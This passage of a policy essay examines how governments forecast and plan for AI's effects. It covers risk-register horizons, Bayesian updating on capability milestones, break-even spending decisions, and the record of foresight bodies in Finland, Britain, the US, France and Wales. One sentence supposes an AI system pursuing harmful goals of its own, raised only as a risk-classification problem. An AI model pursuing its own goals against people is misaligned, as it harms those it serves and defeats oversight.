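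The likelihood threshold probably excludes few of the AI risks that people worry about. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century, spread evenly, is 0.02 per cent over two years, which is 20 times the threshold of 1 in 100,000. The time horizon excludes far more. If a disaster had a 10 per cent chance of happening in the 2030s and none before, an assessment covering 2027 to 2031 would include only the risk in 2030 and 2031.

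Officials can also leave out a risk if they have too little evidence to assess it, which is understandable because an invented likelihood could distort the whole ranking. But for anyone using the ranking to set a budget, leaving a risk out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton warned a House of Lords committee that Britain was probably poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, because the assessment did not capture them well.

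The division between malicious and other risks is awkward for AI too. A terrorist who used AI to make a weapon would fall under the shorter horizon. An AI system that pursued harmful goals of its own would be harder to classify, because it would have no human attacker but would not closely resemble a hazard such as a flood.

Officials can now correct some of this more quickly. Since 2025 they have been able to update individual risks whenever the evidence changes, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). This helps more with preparations that take a year or two than with training doctors or replacing a generation of robots, because a country that first considers a risk five years ahead may already be too late for those.

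### Ranges, conditions and break-even points

Planners could publish probability ranges for AI, as they already do for cyberattacks. A range of 5 to 25 per cent for AGI by 2039 would include the panel's implied 20 per cent but not the estimates of most company leaders. Officials would therefore have to state whose opinions the range covered. They could list dissenting estimates beside it, so that a well-informed minority was not overlooked in favour of the median, as may have happened before the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep.

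Planners could also ask for forecasts under different scenarios for AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists considered several dangers under specific scenarios, which helps to show how much risk rapid progress would add. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they considered the benefits, including a ten-year jump in life expectancy. If people drew their pensions for 30 years instead of 20, each pension would cost about 50% more. The trustees of US Social Security could calculate the effect on their fund without deciding how likely rapid progress is.

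Forecasts can depend on a particular observable event as well. Suppose a minister gives fast AI progress a 20 per cent chance. Forecasters tell her that AI is 90 per cent likely to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by the end of 2027 if progress is fast, and 30 per cent likely if it is slow. If AI reaches that level in time, her estimate should rise to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43 per cent

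If it doesn't, her estimate should fall to about 3 per cent. These figures are invented, but the panel has forecast a similar milestone. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their slower scenarios if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it does more than half of AI research. They warn against doing this automatically, because AI has passed many remarkable milestones, including professional exams, without much change in policy. People argued afterwards about what each milestone meant, and asking forecasters beforehand should at least shorten such arguments.

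A government can make many decisions with only a rough probability. The flexible plan described earlier was best for any chance of fast AI between about 7 and 38 per cent. For a single investment, such as the standby scheme for displaced workers, the break-even probability is the cost divided by the saving. The figures below are invented.

| Decision | Cost now | Saving if AGI arrives by 2039 | Break-even probability |
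|---|---|---|---|
| Design an income scheme | £50 million | £5 billion | 1% |
| Build and test its payment system | £2 billion | £10 billion | 20% |
| Close half the country's law schools | £6 billion | £8 billion | 75% |

If the forecasters a minister trusts give estimates from 10 to 60 per cent, the minister can approve the design and keep the law schools open whichever forecaster is right. Only the decision about the payment system depends on a better forecast. The costs and savings behind each break-even figure are uncertain too. Sarma and colleagues point out, for example, that nobody can count the innovations a new regulation prevented. Ministers should therefore distrust a break-even figure that is close to the forecasts, but a tenfold gap leaves plenty of room for error.

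### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

A long record of short-term forecasts would help settle whether official probabilities would be falsely precise. If a panel's 20 per cent forecasts about AI came true about a fifth of the time, officials would have more reason to publish such figures. Forecasts about hiring and adoption would be more useful than forecasts about test scores, since planners care more about jobs. Even a good record couldn't prove that the same people can forecast the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and experts still disagreed about AI risks after months of debate.

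The disagreement over dates depends on more specific questions. Sarma and colleagues would look at whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can solve kinds of problems that are new to them, and at how much AI research the models do themselves. AI companies hold much of the evidence, and their employees' impressions are a poor substitute for records. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved greatly, but that doesn't make people better at judging their own speed.

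Some results would bring people's estimates closer together than others. In the example of the eight-hour tasks, a colleague who began with a 50 per cent estimate of fast progress would rise to 75 per cent if AI reached the milestone, still about 30 points above the minister's estimate. If AI missed it, the colleague would fall to about 12 per cent, within 10 points of the minister's estimate. Planners should therefore look for milestones that one side considers nearly certain and the other considers unlikely, and set them a few years ahead.

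A government could also test whether politicians would misuse probabilities. It could give some ministries scenarios with rough probability ranges and others the same scenarios without them, then compare their plans. Finland would be a good place for this test because every ministry there already has to work out how it would prepare for each scenario.

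## Whether foresight changes decisions

Foresight units often report that officials use their work, but "use" can mean anything from skimming a summary to cancelling a major project. A policy or budget change that follows a report is better evidence, though the government might have made the same change anyway. It is very rare for anyone to show that foresight caused a particular decision.

### What departments did with Britain's AI scenarios

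The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its first AI scenarios to stress-test policies, and that they are in regular demand. Some of this use is on record. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* is an annex to the government's discussion paper on the most advanced AI, and the health department adapted three of the newer scenarios to its own field. It is much harder to find a law, budget or training programme that a department changed as a result.

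The scenarios may still have affected decisions without leaving a public record, for example if an official tested a draft policy against Take-Off and then dropped the policy. But wide use is weak evidence of influence, because a civil servant who attended a workshop and changed nothing would also count as a user.

The Government Office for Science chooses subjects in a way that makes its influence harder to measure. According to its *Foresight projects*, staff ask whether a project could inform a "significant, identifiable policy outcome" and whether a government strategy is on the way. This is a sensible way to be useful, but it means that policy will often change soon after a report comes out, whatever the report recommends, because the government was about to act on the subject anyway.

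### Thirty years of evidence from Finland

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future for three decades. *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020), based on 14 interviews with members, chairs and senior officials, found mostly indirect influence. Interviewees named reports on welfare reform, digital education and population whose ideas later appeared in government programmes. They also said that some very good reports had no effect, or none for several years.

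The link to the committee is plausible in these cases, but ministries and parties were working on the same subjects, and most of the interviewees had worked in or alongside the committee. Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, call its direct effects on policy "selective at best". They make a stronger case that it changed how the government does foresight. The committee asked the 2015–2019 government to give ministries a larger role in the report on the future, and officials from every ministry worked on the 2025 edition. But ministries had been getting more involved since the early 2000s, so the request may only have sped this up.

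The committee may have had more effect through its members than through its reports. Koskimaa and Raunio counted six prime ministers from 2000 onwards, four of whom had served on it. One of them, Juha Sipilä, pursued policies as prime minister on subjects he had studied there. If parties had filled the committee's 17 places at random from the 200 MPs, an MP who sat for four terms would have had about a 30 per cent chance of serving. Four out of six is well above that, but the sample is tiny, and ambitious MPs interested in the long term may have sought the committee out.

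*A More Future-Oriented Legislature?* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of membership. It compared how much MPs talked about the future in plenary debates before, during and after their time on the committee. Committee members said roughly one more future-focused sentence in every 300 than non-members did. This is the best causal evidence available, because comparing members with their earlier selves allows for the possibility that they were already unusually far-sighted. But the effect is small, and the study measured only speeches. A similar study of votes or budgets would be much more informative.

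The committee's research budget was only about €70,000 a year when Koskimaa and Raunio studied it. Of the 82 formal statements it issued between 2000 and 2018, only one dealt with legislation. It usually replies to the government's report at the end of a parliamentary term, when MPs are busy with other things. Oras Tynkkynen, a Finnish politician, admits in *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism* that some MPs consider the committee second tier.

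The OECD's *Towards an anticipatory innovation governance model in Finland* (2021) describes anticipatory capacity as a government's ability to explore possibilities, experiment and keep learning. A government can have this ability and not use it. *Kohti pitkäjänteistä hallintoa*, a paper by Pitkäjänteisen hallinnon hubi, a Finnish group that promotes long-term government, draws on a later OECD study to conclude that foresight still has limited effect on Finnish decisions. The group blames short-term pressures, uneven foresight skills, and procedures and job descriptions that leave little room for the long term.

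### Eight governments compared

The School of International Futures studied foresight in eight countries for the Government Office for Science, using interviews, published work and a workshop with more than 30 practitioners. The researchers struggled to show direct causal links between a piece of foresight and a policy change, and concluded that foresight falls short of its potential in most governments. They reached this conclusion despite having reasons to find success: the school is paid to help organisations with foresight, its client runs a foresight team, and the two chose the countries partly for how much influence foresight seemed to have there.

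Foresight units tend to measure things that are easier to track than their effect on decisions. Policy Horizons Canada looks at demand from departments, feedback from users and its own continued existence. Demand shows that officials find the work worth their time, but not that it changes what they decide.

The success stories in the study are not much stronger as evidence. One is that Singapore, which has a long tradition of foresight, recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other countries. Its very large reserves and an economy that gained quickly when world trade revived could also explain the recovery. In another, officials in the United Arab Emirates wore a mask that simulated the smell of a smoggy future, and people credited it with influencing climate policy. It may have, but nobody knows what the officials would have decided without it.

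### How easily a government can close a planning body

In August 2025 the US government eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, the office that wrote *Global Trends*. The *Fact Sheet* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives the official reasons. The director, Tulsi Gabbard, accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda, and her staff concluded that a draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards and ran counter to the president's national security priorities. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* relays a different explanation from former officials, who told The New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

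Outsiders can't judge the draft's quality without seeing it. But in both accounts it clashed with what the president wanted, and a government worried only about quality could have ordered a rewrite. ODNI reassigned the work of several other centres it was cutting back, but named no successor for this group or its report.

France reorganised its planning bodies in the same year but continued their work. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2025-450 du 23 mai 2025* (2025) replaced France Stratégie and the Haut-Commissariat au Plan with a single high commission for strategy and planning, which took on their staff. The new body must publish its reports and send an annual report to parliament. However, the prime minister approves its work programme, and the government can change all of these rules by decree.

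The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan (2025) traces its history to the planning commission of 1946, through successors created in 2006, 2013 and 2020. In June 2026, when it was due to give the president its long-term study "France 2035, France 2050", 16 members of parliament proposed abolishing it from January 2027. Tryzna, Juvin and colleagues (2026), in *Proposition de loi portant sur la suppression du Haut-commissariat*, argue that it duplicates the ministries' work and lets them neglect their own long-term thinking. In an earlier amendment in the Assemblée nationale, opponents complained that the Haut-Commissariat au Plan had produced only 18 notes in four years and had no real influence on decisions. That judgement is partisan, but it is hard to refute without a record of what the body's work changed.

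| Body | Legal basis | What it takes to end it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Strategic Futures Group | Unit inside an intelligence office | A decision by the office's director | Eliminated in 2025 |
| French high commission | Government decree | A new decree, or a law | Created by merger in 2025; bill to abolish it in 2026 |
| Finnish Committee for the Future | Parliament's standing orders | A change to the standing orders | Permanent since 2000 |
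| Welsh Future Generations Commissioner | Act of 2015 | A new law | In post since 2016 |

A law protects a foresight body better than a decree does, but it doesn't guarantee funding. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995 without repealing the law. Finland's committee has survived with fairly weak legal protection because MPs founded it and, as Koskimaa and Raunio found, nobody has much reason to get rid of it. In Sweden, where foresight belonged to the executive, incoming governments usually stopped their predecessors' projects.

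The Finnish committee has gained this safety partly by avoiding party conflict. It works more like an academic seminar than a normal committee, and its research reports rarely make explicit political recommendations. If many Finns start losing their jobs to AI, parties will disagree about taxes and benefits, and members will have to choose between agreeing on a report with little substance and producing a useful one that divides them.

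Wales has gone furthest in putting long-term thinking into law. Its public bodies must consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and the commissioner assesses how well they do so. They must also publish replies to the commissioner's recommendations, giving reasons for any they reject. In 2019 the Welsh first minister cancelled a planned motorway near Newport that the commissioner had publicly opposed. The first minister cited cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear whether the commissioner influenced the decision.

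### Why ministers leave reports on the shelf

Ministers who ignore a good foresight report may be acting rationally. Take the payment system for displaced workers described earlier, which costs £2 billion to build and saves £10 billion if the country needs it. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of needing it in the next 20 years, spread evenly. The expected saving is £4 billion, so the country should build it. A minister who expects to leave office in two years has only a 4 per cent chance of needing it before then, so the expected saving in that time is £400 million. The £2 billion would come out of this year's budget, and voters would see nothing for it.

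Civil servants have their own reasons for caution. A scenario in which unemployment reaches recession levels can lead to headlines about the minister who commissioned it. After the closure in Washington, an American analyst might hesitate to write one. Finnish civil servants have some protection because they write their scenarios without political direction, so ministers can disown the gloomier passages.

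Some foresight staff told the School of International Futures that colleagues saw their skills as contrary to what policymaking required. Singapore, by contrast, trains civil servants in foresight early in their careers and considers related abilities when promoting them. This probably makes officials more willing to listen, though the study doesn't measure whether it changes their decisions.

AI adds a problem of speed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report shows that the British government launched its main AI plan in January 2025 and met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions within about a year. The government did not publish its full report on the AI scenarios until April 2025, although officials had written the scenarios and released a summary in 2023. The department then helped produce the 2026 edition, which should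 bring the people writing scenarios closer to those spending the money. This matters because officials elsewhere often find central foresight units too far removed from their daily work.

### Making a reply, a budget or a test count

#### Duties to respond

The simplest remedy is to require governments to respond. Finland's government reports every year on what it has done about the committee's resolutions. The Inter-Parliamentary Union describes the resolutions as binding for the rest of a government's term, but Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees said they stay in force until the committee ends them, even after an election. If so, they are a rare way to hold successive governments to the same request. But many resolutions are so general that several ministries share responsibility for them, which makes compliance hard to check.

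A duty to do foresight achieves little if nobody enforces it. Since 1974 the US House of Representatives has required nearly all its standing committees to do forecasting in their fields. Practitioners told the School of International Futures that very few committees followed the rule and that they faced no consequences for ignoring it. New Zealand has a more precise law, which requires the head of each government department to produce a long-term briefing every three years. This makes it easy to see who has failed to write one, but ministers can still ignore the briefings' recommendations.

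The evidence therefore favours putting narrow questions to a named person. For example, a parliament could ask the employment minister to explain by March how the benefits agency would pay two million new claimants within three months, and ask the auditor to check the answer. A broad request to "prepare for AI's effects on work" is easier to answer with general statements of intent.

#### Links to budgets

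Ministries would find it harder to ignore foresight if their funding depended on it. A treasury could require ministries to show how any programme lasting more than ten years would perform under slow and fast AI progress before funding it. There is almost no evidence on whether this works. The School of International Futures found no treasury that used its powers to make governments look far ahead before deciding where to invest. Singapore, as the School describes it, comes close to an exception because a unit under the finance ministry is responsible for building futures work into ministries' budgets, but the School gives no results for it.

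Ministries might treat the requirement as paperwork. Sustainable Governance Indicators, an international comparison of governments, reports for example that Finnish officials tend to write impact assessments to help bills pass, and that the assessments rarely lead to significant changes. A treasury would have to refuse to fund a few weak proposals before ministries took the test seriously.

Finland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have set up large funds outside government to pay for long-term work. This protects the researchers from the yearly budget round but does not make ministers more likely to read their research, and politicians can still cut the funds.

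#### Regular stress tests

The UK government asks departments to test their plans against its AI scenarios. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), officials should ask whether a plan still works in each scenario, where it fails, and what they would need to monitor to tell which scenario is emerging. They can also choose a future they want and work backwards to the actions it requires.

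Britain's pandemic exercises revealed serious gaps that officials then left open, so a test alone is not enough. Bank stress tests have more effect because a regulator acts on the results. The US Federal Reserve uses them to set how much capital each large bank must hold, requiring more from banks that do badly. A government could copy this by holding back part of a programme's money until the department fixes the weaknesses its test revealed.

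Departments could also produce the missing evidence at very little cost. Officials would write down what they intended to do and spend before each test, and again six months later. If half the departments ran their tests this year and the other half next year, the government could compare how plans changed in the two groups. The comparison would be rough, with only about 20 departments and AI news affecting both groups, but it would be better evidence than a count of workshops.
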